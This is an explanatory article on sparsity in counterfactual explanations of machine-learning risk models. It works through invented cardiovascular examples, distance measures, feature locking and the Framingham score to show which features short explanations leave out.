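# Sparsity in counterfactual explanations: what short explanations do for non-expert users and what they hide

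## What a counterfactual explanation is and what sparsity measures

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by describing a slightly different case that the model would have decided the other way. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The explanation names some of the model's inputs, called features, and the values that would have changed the decision, but it doesn't describe the model's inner workings. Researchers call an explanation sparse if it names only one or two features. Many of them consider sparsity a merit because, they argue, people with no training in machine learning can follow a short explanation but get lost in a long one.

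Medicine is a hard test of that argument because doctors and patients already act on the output of risk models, and a feature left out of an explanation may be the one a doctor would have questioned.

### Risk models and thresholds

A clinical risk model is a function that takes a patient's features, such as age, systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two numbers in a reading) and smoking, and returns the probability that such a patient will have a particular event within a set number of years. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish this from diagnosis, where the disease is usually already there and the model helps to find it. The difference matters for explanation because further tests can often settle a diagnosis soon. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast for one patient during the appointment, so the doctor has to rely on the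 model's track record and the explanation.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the level of risk at which the recommendation changes. Current American heart guidelines, for example, use the PREVENT-ASCVD equations to estimate a person's risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe these equations as more accurate than the older set they replace. White (2026), in *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, classes ten-year risk as low below 3%, borderline from 3% to just under 5%, intermediate from 5% to just under 10%, and high from 10% up. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are considered from 3%. According to the guideline material in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), trials in people without earlier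 cardiovascular disease showed more benefit than potential harm at or above that rate of events.

So people with risks of 2.9% and 3.1% fall on different sides of the threshold, although their risks hardly differ. A counterfactual explanation of the recommendation only needs to explain which side a person falls on, not the percentage itself.

### The counterfactual as a search problem

Write x for the list of a patient's feature values and f(x) for the decision. A counterfactual is any other list x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x). There are usually a great many of these, most of them useless, since a healthy twenty-year-old stranger would qualify. Methods therefore look for a near one. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, put the task as a constrained minimisation:

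minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here y′ is the decision the person would have preferred, and d is a measure of how far apart the two cases are. The patient reads the result as a sentence: "If your systolic blood pressure had been 129 instead of 150, the program would not have recommended a statin."

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the method its name and general form in machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which is also the source of the example of the loan applicant with £30,000. They borrowed from philosophy, where David Lewis and others had analysed "what if" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, point to a forerunner in computing by David Martens and Foster Provost, whose method looked for words to remove from a document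 so that a classifier would change its label. The 2017 definition also covers measurements such as blood pressure, to which that approach did not carry over easily. Under this definition, a score came out because certain variables had certain values, and a different score would have come out if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same.

Much of the appeal of counterfactuals was legal and practical. Lawyers were arguing over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Companies had trade secrets to protect, and a large model has millions of internal values, too many for a layperson to follow. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights. A counterfactual avoids both problems because a company can produce one without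 disclosing the model, and a layperson can read it without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time.

Verma and colleagues are more reserved about the first aim. In their view, a counterfactual suggests how to get a different decision but does not explicitly answer why the original one was made. This seems right, at least for a single counterfactual, and the invented patient below shows why.

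Medicine was there from the start. Wachter and colleagues trained a second network on a database of women of Pima heritage, with eight features including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, to give a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. Then they asked what would have to differ for each woman to score 0.5. In practice they minimised

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f now stands for the score and y′ for the target, and they raised the weight λ until the score came close enough. For the first woman the answer was a single number: with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 she would have scored 0.51. For the third it took two changes, one to plasma glucose and one to insulin. The remaining features do not appear in the sentences at all.

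### Counting the changes

To measure sparsity, we count the features that differ between the person and the counterfactual. The lower the count, the sparser the explanation. The count is one for the first woman's explanation and two for the third woman's. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use the standard name for this count, the Hamming distance between two cases.

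Sparsity counts how many features change, regardless of the size of each change, so a sparse explanation can still require a large change. In an example from Brughmans and colleagues, advice to earn $200 more and advice to earn $10,000 more are equally sparse because each changes only income. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) describes a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who is denied a loan. The explanation is that fifteen years of history would have changed the decision. This changes only one feature and is true of the model, but it describes someone who began borrowing at six. Conversely, a counterfactual that changes every feature slightly may be very close to the person's original data without being sparse. Wachter and colleagues addressed this by choosing a weighted L1 distance, which tends to leave most features unchanged.

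A sparse explanation also doesn't imply a small model. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish global sparsity, the number of components in the whole model, from the sparsity of one decision. They measure the sparsity of a decision by setting features to a typical reference value, such as the population average, and counting the fewest replacements that reverse it. In their example, an applicant's missing credit history outweighs a job, a bank account and a clean criminal record. Supplying the history would reverse the decision, so the count is one, however many features the model contains. On common types of model, the count was usually low without any special effort to reduce it.

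That helps anyone who wants short explanations, but it also means that brevity is poor evidence about the model behind them. A patient who reads an explanation that mentions one feature cannot tell whether the model uses four features or four hundred.

### One patient, three explanations

Take an invented man of 60 who does not smoke. His systolic pressure is 150 and his LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, is 130 mg/dL. An equally invented model, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic and no medical standing, computes ten-year risk in per cent:

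risk = 0.5 + 0.08 × (age − 40) + 0.02 × (pressure − 100) + 0.005 × (LDL − 70) + 1 for smokers

The model covers people aged 40 to 79 with a blood pressure of at least 100 and an LDL of at least 70. For this man the sum is 0.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0, or 3.4%. This is above the 3% threshold, so the program recommends a statin.

His counterfactual is the sentence about blood pressure quoted earlier. With a blood pressure of 129, his risk would be 2.98%, just under the line. Changing his cholesterol alone would not be enough, because even an LDL of 70 leaves his risk at 3.1%. Changing his age to 54 would bring it to 2.92%, but he cannot change his age, and designers often lock such features so that the method cannot alter them. Sun and colleagues build this option into their measure and use age as the example. With age locked, blood pressure is the only single feature that can bring him under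 the line.

A feature attribution takes another form. It gives every feature a score for its contribution to this one prediction. The best-known tool for producing such scores is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players: each feature gets the average difference it makes to the expected output when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the values could become known. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, and if the features are independent of one another, the rule shrinks to something one can do by hand:

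score = weight × (the person's value − the average value)

Suppose the average patient is 50, with a blood pressure of 125 and an LDL of 110, and one in five patients smokes. The average risk is then 2.2%. The man's age adds 0.8 percentage points, his blood pressure adds 0.5, his LDL adds 0.1, and not smoking subtracts 0.2. These scores sum to 1.2 points, the difference between the average risk of 2.2% and his risk of 3.4%.

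A sufficient-feature explanation, which logicians call abductive, gives a smallest set of the man's values that fixes the decision whatever his other values are. Here the set is his age and blood pressure. With those two fixed, his risk would still be 3.1% even if he had the best possible cholesterol and didn't smoke. Neither value is enough alone, because the risk could fall to 2.1% with only his age fixed and to 1.5% with only his blood pressure fixed.

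| Feature | His value | Average | Attribution (percentage points) | Counterfactual | Sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 50 | +0.8 | 60 (locked) | 60 |
| Systolic pressure | 150 | 125 | +0.5 | 129 | 150 |
| LDL cholesterol | 130 | 110 | +0.1 | 130 | any value |
| Smoking | no | 1 in 5 | −0.2 | no | either |

The last two columns are exactly related. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats sufficient sets as answers to "why?" and minimal sets of changes as answers to "why not something else?", and links the two by a duality. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every minimal set of changes, and the complete list of either kind determines the other. This man has two minimal sets of changes, age alone and pressure alone, so a sufficient set must contain both features. Someone shown both changes could therefore work out the "why".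 If age is locked, only the pressure change is shown, which gives half of the reason for the decision.

People also confuse sparsity with showing only the top few scores from the attribution column. If this man's list is cut to its first entry, it names only age. The sparsest usable counterfactual also names one feature, but a different one. A designer chooses how many scores to show, whereas the number of changes in a sparsest counterfactual depends on what it takes to reverse the particular decision. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) contains a similar contrast, prepared as interview material for Dutch clinicians. For a made-up intensive-care patient, SHAP ranked feature X5 first, while the counterfactual changed X1 and X3 and left X5 alone.

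A list of the top-scoring features can even omit the one that determines the output. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a small model with three features in which, for the case at hand, the first feature's value determines the output whatever the other two are. SHAP scores that first feature at zero and the other two at about 0.08 and −0.5, so a list of the top two would contain only the features that cannot change the output. They trace the fault to the way SHAP sets up the game and propose a corrected version. The additive model above is too simple for this to happen, but most models that need explaining are complex enough for it.

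### What the reader may have needed

The 60-year-old's explanation is a short, true sentence about his blood pressure, but it leaves out that his age did more to put him above the average. Sun and colleagues justify sparse explanations partly by the familiar estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but his four features are within that limit. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, they add that a person subject to a decision does not care about variables that played no part in it. That is reasonable, but a feature that stays the same in the counterfactual may still have played a large part in the decision.

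Wachter and colleagues recognized this gap from the outset, and their law-school network illustrates it. The network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For two black students, the counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed their race to white. For three white students, it changed only the exam score. All five explanations came from the same network, with the same dependence on race, but the three shorter ones did not show that dependence. The paper therefore warns that an attribute's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the attribute is irrelevant. Röber and colleagues raise a similar concern about clinical explanations, mainly attribution charts, where an explanation that is too simple may hide information that would have raised a doubt.

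A short explanation is easier for a non-expert to understand, but it may leave out what that reader needed to know, including any sign that the model relies too much on a feature. How much this matters probably depends on who is reading and why. The sentence about blood pressure may be enough for a patient who wants to know what he could work on, but his doctor, who has to decide whether to believe the recommendation, might have wanted to hear about his age.

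## How the measure of distance decides which features are named

A counterfactual search returns the nearest case that gets a different decision, so designers have to choose how to measure distance. Their choice can determine whether the 60-year-old's explanation names his age, his blood pressure or all his features. Designers mostly choose among three measures, and for a simple model one can work out exactly which features the explanation will name under each.

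### Three measures of a change

Write δ for the list of changes x′ − x, so that δ₁ is the change in the first feature, δ₂ the change in the second, and so on. The three measures are:

L0 = the number of changes that are not zero

L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

L0 counts the changed features, and this count defines sparsity. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. Each defines a different optimisation problem, which is to find the x′ closest to x by that measure among those for which f(x′) = y′. For example, one change of 2 is shorter than two changes of 1 under L0 (1 against 2), equal under L1 (both total 2), and longer under L2 (2 against about 1.41). Because L2 squares each change, large changes add disproportionately to the distance, so minimising it tends to spread the change over many features.

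The term "sparse" can mislead because it doesn't always refer to the number of features changed. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call a counterfactual sparse if it makes the smallest change as measured by a distance, usually L1 or L2. By that definition, an explanation that changes every feature can count as sparse.

### A linear score, worked through

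Take a model that computes a score w·x + b. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b, chosen so that the threshold is at zero. The features are standardised, meaning that each is measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for age, 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.3 for cholesterol, and that a patient's score is 0.49 above the threshold. To bring him down to it, the changes must satisfy

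0.8 δ(age) + 0.5 δ(pressure) + 0.3 δ(cholesterol) = −0.49

For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. It states that |w·δ| is at most the L2 length of w times the L2 length of δ, with equality only when δ is proportional to w. The smallest change is therefore

δ = −(0.49 / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.98. Each change is half the corresponding weight with the sign reversed: −0.40, −0.25 and −0.15. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reaches the same step along w by calculus. A reader who knows the rule can recover the weights up to a common factor, since the changes stand in the ratio 8 to 5 to 3.

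L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features. Lowering age by one unit lowers the score by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.3 for cholesterol. Because age has the largest effect per unit, the smallest total change that lowers the score by the required 0.49 is to age alone, by −0.49/0.8, or −0.61. If age is locked, the whole change falls on blood pressure, by −0.49/0.5, or −0.98.

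L0 distance counts only how many features change, so it doesn't determine which feature an explanation names. Changing age alone, blood pressure alone or cholesterol alone would each alter the prediction if the value can move far enough, and each counts as one change.

| Measure | Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| L2, age locked | 0 | −0.72 | −0.43 |
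| L1 | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, age locked | 0 | −0.98 | 0 |
| L0 (any one of the three) | −0.61 | −0.98 | −1.63 |

If one standard deviation is 10 years for age and 20 points for blood pressure, the L1 explanation is that the patient would have had to be six years younger. With age held fixed, the explanation is that his blood pressure would have had to be about 20 points lower.

L1 and L2 belong to a larger family of distances, Lp, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a formula for the whole family. The change in each feature is proportional to its weight raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the change becomes concentrated in the feature with the largest weight. L∞ is at the other extreme and restricts the maximum change across all features, as *GeCo* (2021) explains. It would change all three of this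 patient's features by the same amount, −0.31. That explanation names every feature but shows nothing about their relative weights, so a long explanation can also hide information.

### Locks and ties

When every feature is allowed to change, minimizing L1 distance produces an explanation that names only the feature with the largest weight, so a short explanation doesn't necessarily hide heavy reliance on a feature. A doctor who suspected that the model relied too heavily on age would see age mentioned if it had the largest weight, but not how far its weight exceeded the others.

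But if the designer locks age, the same method produces an equally short sentence about blood pressure. The table shows that the lock also hides age from the L2 explanation. A milder rule can have the same effect, such as the requirement in *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) that age in a counterfactual be no lower than the person's present age. If age raises risk in the model, making a high-risk patient older only moves him further from the threshold, so a smallest-change explanation of his high risk will never mention age.

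*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that focusing on what is easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and people might then believe that factors under their control had decided the outcome. Operators can easily lock features so that explanations never change them. For example, DiCE, a tool that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), lets its operator list the features that may vary. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that if the operator leaves sensitive features off the list, the explanations will never flag discrimination.

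Ties can also leave the heaviest feature out of the explanation. The patient's three single changes are equally sparse, so they tie under L0 and another rule has to choose among them. A rule that takes the smallest change selects age, while one that takes whatever the patient can most easily alter selects blood pressure or cholesterol. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, regard any such tie-breaking as arbitrary and treat frequent ties as a sign that the criterion does not distinguish enough between explanations.

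They also show how a company could exploit the choice of distance. In their invented loan case, the sparsest of five candidate explanations changes income and gender. A lender who would rather not mention gender can look at the candidates and then say that he ranks them by L2 distance on rescaled features. The closest explanation is then a longer one that leaves out gender and changes income, type of employment and age. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that changes income and gender.

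In a test on census data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided explanations that named sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor checking the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, because each chosen explanation was as short as the best alternative. Among the first 100 cases, eight would have exposed the provider because a shorter explanation existed.

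### Units and reference groups

The L1 rule picks the feature with the largest weight, but the size of a weight depends on the feature's units. In the earlier model of the 60-year-old, each year of age adds 0.08 percentage points of risk and each point of blood pressure adds 0.02. His risk must fall by a little over 0.4 percentage points, which takes about 5 years of age or about 20 points of blood pressure. With age unlocked, L1 picks age because 5 is less than 20. If the clinic records age in months, the 5 years become 60 months, and L1 picks blood pressure instead, even though the man and the model are the same.

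In the law-school network that Wachter and colleagues trained, the choice of distance changed which features the explanation named. Their first student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, and they searched for changes that would have given her an average prediction. L2 on the raw numbers mainly changed her grades, giving an average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they adjusted for the spread of each feature, L2 gave grades of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. L1 with a similar adjustment changed only the exam score, to 34.0. The raw distance favoured changing grades because they span a much smaller numerical range, and for another student it proposed a grade average of −1.6.

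Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median. *GradCFA* (2026) still does this. For a linear model, L1 then picks the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. The choice no longer depends on units, but it now depends on the reference group. Suppose the MAD is 8 years for age and 10 points for blood pressure. In the 60-year-old's model, the products are 0.64 for age and 0.20 for blood pressure, so L1 picks age. In a clinic where nearly everyone is about 60 and the MAD for age is 2 years, the product for age falls to 0.16 while the one for blood pressure stays at 0.20, so L1 picks blood pressure.

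*The Hidden Assumptions* makes the same point about two lenders. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. The paper calls such scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view and suggests that a better measure would be how hard a change really is to make, though that differs from person to person.

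*Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) notes that yes-or-no features have a MAD of zero, so one cannot divide by it. By default, Mothilal and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. A switch from smoker to non-smoker then adds 1 to the distance, while a moderate fall in blood pressure adds only a fraction. Hinns and colleagues observe that this kind of scaling favours changes to continuous features in the ranking, so a model could rely a good deal on smoking before the explanation mentioned it.

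### Models that bend

Most models that need explaining are not linear. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) relies on the fact that a linear model can approximate a non-linear one near a given point, using the local slopes as weights. This helps only if the threshold is close enough for the slopes to remain accurate all the way to it.

Suppose that in the three-feature example, lowering age by more than 0.3 standard deviations has no further effect. Age can then supply only 0.24 of the 0.49 needed. The smallest L1 change lowers age by the full 0.30 and makes up the rest by lowering blood pressure by 0.50, for a total of 0.80. Lowering blood pressure alone would still be enough, but it would have to fall by 0.98. L1 therefore no longer finds the sparsest explanation, which leaves out age even though age has the steepest slope at the patient's starting point. Limiting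 how far a feature may move has the same effect, even in a linear model.

Models built from many decision trees differ most from linear models. Their scores change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and there is no local weight for the distance measure to act on. Brughmans and colleagues point out that such models are often among the best performers on tabular data, the kind of input most clinical risk models use.

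### How methods keep the count low

Designers who want few changes could minimise L0 directly, but this count jumps by one as soon as a feature moves and then stays flat however far the feature goes, so a search that follows slopes has no slope to follow. Mothilal and colleagues leave the count out of their objective because it is non-convex, which means that a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) includes the count and uses an optimiser that can handle non-convex functions.

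The usual substitute for counting changed features is an L1 penalty. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that, with a linear model, this penalty turns the search into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues instead use Lp penalties with p below 1, which are closer to a count of changed features. They report sparser explanations.

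Some models allow an exact limit on how many features a counterfactual changes. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) uses an on-off variable to record whether each feature changed, and limits how many of these variables can be on. Scorecards award points for ranges of each feature, much as the points version of the Framingham heart score does.

*GradCFA* counts a feature as changed only if it moves by at least a tolerance that the user chooses, so the number of changed features also depends on that setting. With a tolerance of 0.2, the cholesterol change in the table's L2 explanation would not count, and the explanation would have two changed features instead of three.

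Another approach is to find any counterfactual first and then undo changes one by one as long as the new decision holds. DiCE does this for small changes in continuous features. The order in which changes are undone can determine which features the explanation names. Suppose a search has lowered age by 0.65, blood pressure by 1.0 and cholesterol by 0.2 in the linear example. These changes reduce the score by 0.52, 0.50 and 0.06, which together is far more than the 0.49 required. After restoring cholesterol to its original value, the program can restore either blood pressure, which leaves age as the explanation, or age, which leaves blood pressure. Both results are correct, and each names one feature. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) avoids depending on a single order by exploring the different removals and then choosing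 the resulting explanation with the smallest distance from the original input.

A third approach copies values from real people. NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, finds the nearest person in the training data whom the model correctly puts in the other class. It then copies that person's values into the case one feature at a time until the decision changes. At each step, the sparsity version copies the value that moves the score most. Since copying every value would reproduce the real person, the method always finds a counterfactual.

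The features it names depend on which patient is the nearest neighbour. Suppose the nearest low-risk patient is 0.1 standard deviations younger, with blood pressure lower by 0.9 and cholesterol by 0.5. Copying the blood pressure lowers the score by 0.45, which is not quite enough for a low-risk prediction, but copying the cholesterol as well is enough. Age has the largest weight in the model but doesn't appear in the explanation because the two patients are nearly the same age.

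### A comparison on breast cancer data

Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, compared several of these approaches on a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest used 62 features to sort breast cancer patients into a lower-risk and a higher-risk group. For 60 patients whom the forest had placed in the lower-risk group, each method looked for changes to the patient's feature values that would make the forest place them in the higher-risk group.

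| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Mean features changed |
|---|---|---|
| FCA-CF (the authors' own) | Search guided by attributes that real patients share, then greedy removal | 2.37 |
| NICE | Copies a real patient's values until the decision changes | 11.87 |
| FACE | Returns a real patient from the other group whole | 55.68 |
| Wachter-style | Minimises a squared L2 penalty | 61.62 |

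A fifth method, a version of DiCE, changed the decision in only a third of cases.

Isa and colleagues' own method was the sparsest by a wide margin, but the comparison was unfair to some of the others. Their implementation of FACE could hardly score well because it compares two real patients, who differ on almost every feature. Their Wachter-style method used a squared L2 penalty, although Wachter and colleagues had recommended L1 because it changes few features. It also had to estimate slopes on a forest that has almost none. Isa and colleagues concede that its figure of 61.62 does not fairly represent the method on models with usable slopes.

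Greedy removal accounts for much of the rest of the gap. When Isa and colleagues disabled that step and the reward for sparsity, their method's mean number of changes rose from 2.37 to 5.05. Disabling the guidance from shared attributes instead raised it only to 3.32. Greedy removal would also work on counterfactuals from the other methods, but their descriptions of those methods include no such step. With all three disabled, their method averaged 7.40 changes, still fewer than NICE, so greedy removal probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

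The task itself may also have favoured short explanations. Isa and colleagues labelled a patient high-risk if she had any one of four things: an advanced stage, cancer in the lymph nodes, distant spread or a triple-negative tumour (one that lacks three common receptors). They list all four among the clinical features they extracted. Under a rule like that, one change is enough to make a low-risk patient high-risk, so if a forest has learned the rule, a few changes should often be enough to flip its prediction. More changes might well be needed with a risk score that adds up many small contributions.

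These figures are also only counts, so they don't show whether the two or three features FCA-CF named were the ones the forest relied on most. FCA-CF's clean-up undoes the least important changes first, which should help, but the guided part of its search uses only 13 features chosen in advance.

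## What a short explanation leaves out of a cardiovascular risk score

So far the worked examples have used invented models. The Framingham Risk Score is a real one, and it is simple enough to check by hand. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 and has followed thousands of people. Statisticians converted the study's regression coefficients into points, so a doctor can add up a patient's risk from a printed table. American guidelines now use the PREVENT equations, but the Brazilian Society of Cardiology uses Framingham, and Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, built a program that explains its results. They print these points for men:

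| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 30–34: 0; 35–39: 2; 40–44: 5; 45–49: 6; 50–54: 8; 55–59: 10; 60–64: 11; 65–69: 12; 70–74: 14; 75 and over: 15 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dL) | under 160: 0; 160–199: 1; 200–239: 2; 240–279: 3; 280 and over: 4 |
| HDL cholesterol (mg/dL) | 60 and over: −2; 50–59: −1; 45–49: 0; 35–44: 1; under 35: 2 |
| Systolic pressure, untreated | under 120: −2; 120–129: 0; 130–139: 1; 140–159: 2; 160 and over: 3 |
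| Systolic pressure, on medication | under 120: 0; 120–129: 2; 130–139: 3; 140–159: 4; 160 and over: 5 |
| Smoker | 4 |
| Diabetes | 3 |

HDL is the cholesterol associated with lower risk, so high values subtract points. For a man, 14 points mean a risk of 18.4% and 15 points mean 21.6%. Risk counts as moderate from 6% and high from 20%, so a man moves from moderate to high risk at 15 points. Because this table is the whole model for men, readers can see exactly what an explanation leaves out.

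### The fifteenth point

Take a 64-year-old man who neither smokes nor has diabetes. His total cholesterol is 220, his HDL is 47, and his systolic pressure is 145 without medication. He gets 11 points for age, 2 for total cholesterol, 2 for blood pressure and none for anything else. His total of 15 points corresponds to a risk of 21.6%, which is high.

His risk would be moderate if his score were one point lower. A blood pressure of 139, a total cholesterol of 199, an HDL of 50 or an age of 59 would each lower it by that point. Each gives a correct counterfactual explanation that changes one feature, so all four are equally sparse.

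None of the four explanations shows that age supplies 11 of his 15 points. The one that mentions age shows only that being five years younger would have been enough, which makes age look no more important than three units of HDL. A counterfactual accounts only for the point that put him over the threshold and leaves out the other 14.

The 11 points for age are relative to a man in his early thirties, whose age earns no points. With the same cholesterol and blood pressure, that younger man would have 4 points and a risk of 3.3%. But even at his age, the 64-year-old would have 7 points and a low risk of 5.6% if his cholesterol, HDL and blood pressure were the best possible.

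A sufficient-feature explanation would at least mention his age. Any one of the four changes alone would change the result, so by the duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, a sufficient set must contain all four features. Taking his sex as given, those four are also sufficient. This explanation is four times as long as the counterfactual, but it doesn't show how the points divide among the features either.

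### Minimality and locking

Age can be missing from a counterfactual for two separate reasons. One is minimality, which means the explanation includes only as many changes as it takes to reverse the decision. The other is locking, which means the method isn't allowed to change age. A second patient helps to tell the two apart.

Bezerra and colleagues use the example of a 70-year-old man with diabetes who doesn't smoke. His total cholesterol is 283, his HDL is 30, and his systolic pressure is 170 without medication. He has 26 points: 14 for age, 4 for cholesterol, 3 for blood pressure, 3 for diabetes and 2 for HDL. His risk is above 30%, and he would have to lose 12 points to leave the high-risk group.

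With age locked, he can lose at most 5 points through blood pressure, 4 through cholesterol, 4 through HDL and 3 through diabetes. No two of these reach 12 points, but any three that include blood pressure do, so his shortest explanation has three changes. If the designer also locks diabetes, the only possible set is blood pressure, cholesterol and HDL.

If age can vary, one change is enough. A man aged 35 to 39 gets 2 points for age instead of this man's 14, which would lower his total to exactly 14. No other single change would bring the total near that, so the sparsest explanation is that he would have been at moderate risk if he had been 39.

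| | Man of 64 | Man of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Age locked, one shortest explanation | Blood pressure, cholesterol or HDL | Blood pressure and two of cholesterol, HDL and diabetes |
| Age locked, every minimal explanation | Blood pressure; cholesterol; HDL | All three such sets of three |
| Age unlocked, one shortest explanation | Any one of the four, including age | Age |
| Age unlocked, every minimal explanation | All four | Age, and the three sets of three |

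The explanation for the man of 70 omits age only because age is locked, and locking it also makes the explanation longer. For the man of 64, unlocking age may change nothing, because the method still has to pick one of four tied explanations and its distance measure may favour another feature. He would see age if he were shown every minimal explanation, but only with age unlocked. Offering users more alternatives therefore fixes the omissions caused by minimality but leaves the locked features hidden.

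The shortest explanation can also leave out the features a patient could do something about. For the man of 70, the shortest true explanation is "If you had been 39", which omits the 12 points that come from his cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and HDL.

Bezerra and colleagues report a sufficient-feature explanation for him that consists of age, blood pressure and diabetes. They point out that it omits cholesterol, although cholesterol gives him more points than blood pressure or diabetes. It can do so because a sufficient set depends on how far each feature's points could fall, not on how many points it gives. His blood pressure points could fall by five, from 3 to −2, while his cholesterol points could fall by only four. On the men's table, age and blood pressure would be enough without diabetes, because together they give 17 points and the best values of the other features subtract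 only 2. But the published set leaves out sex, so it has to hold on the women's table too, which is presumably why it needs diabetes.

### All 22,000 combinations

Bezerra and colleagues ran their program on every combination of bands in the men's and women's tables, 22,000 in all. They encoded the score as logical rules and gave them to a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of rules is consistent. To find a sufficient set, they removed features one at a time, leaving a feature out if the rest still guaranteed the risk category. To find a counterfactual, they went through the changeable features one at a time, fixing each at its current value if a lower category was still possible. The features they could not fix became the explanation. They never allowed age or sex to change.

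Of the counterfactuals, 82% changed one or two features, and almost half changed just one. They covered only the combinations with moderate or high risk, since low risk has no lower category. The method guarantees that no named feature is superfluous, but a different, smaller set may exist, so one or two changes might be enough in more than 82% of cases. The sufficient-feature explanations were much longer. About 78% of them needed five or more features, and none had fewer than three.

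The two kinds of explanation also named different features:

| Feature | In sufficient-feature explanations (%) | In counterfactuals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98.2 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 92.4 | 43.7 |
| Smoking | 71.2 | 12.9 |
| HDL cholesterol | 66.3 | 26.2 |
| Total cholesterol | 59.5 | 42.1 |
| Blood pressure medication | 51.2 | 31.3 |
| Sex | 29.9 | 0 |

The published frequencies omit diabetes, but the lengths of the explanations imply that it appeared in about three quarters of the sufficient sets and a fifth of the counterfactuals.

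Age appears in 98.2% of the sufficient-set explanations and in none of the counterfactual ones. Bezerra and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that their explanations match clinical practice, because the first kind shows what drives the risk and the second shows what doctors can treat. But age is missing from the counterfactuals because of the decision to lock it, not because of how the score works. Létoffé and colleagues state the general rule that if every feature may change, a feature in some sufficient set also belongs to some minimal set of changes. So if age may change, some minimal change of category involves it for at least 98.2% of the combinations, although for a person at low or moderate risk the change may be to a higher category.

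These percentages describe the points table, not a population of patients. Each combination counts once, so a diabetic smoker in his early thirties with severe, treated high blood pressure has the same weight as a healthy man of 50. In a clinic, the share of explanations with one or two changes could be higher or lower, depending on how many patients are close to a threshold.

### Why the score relies on age

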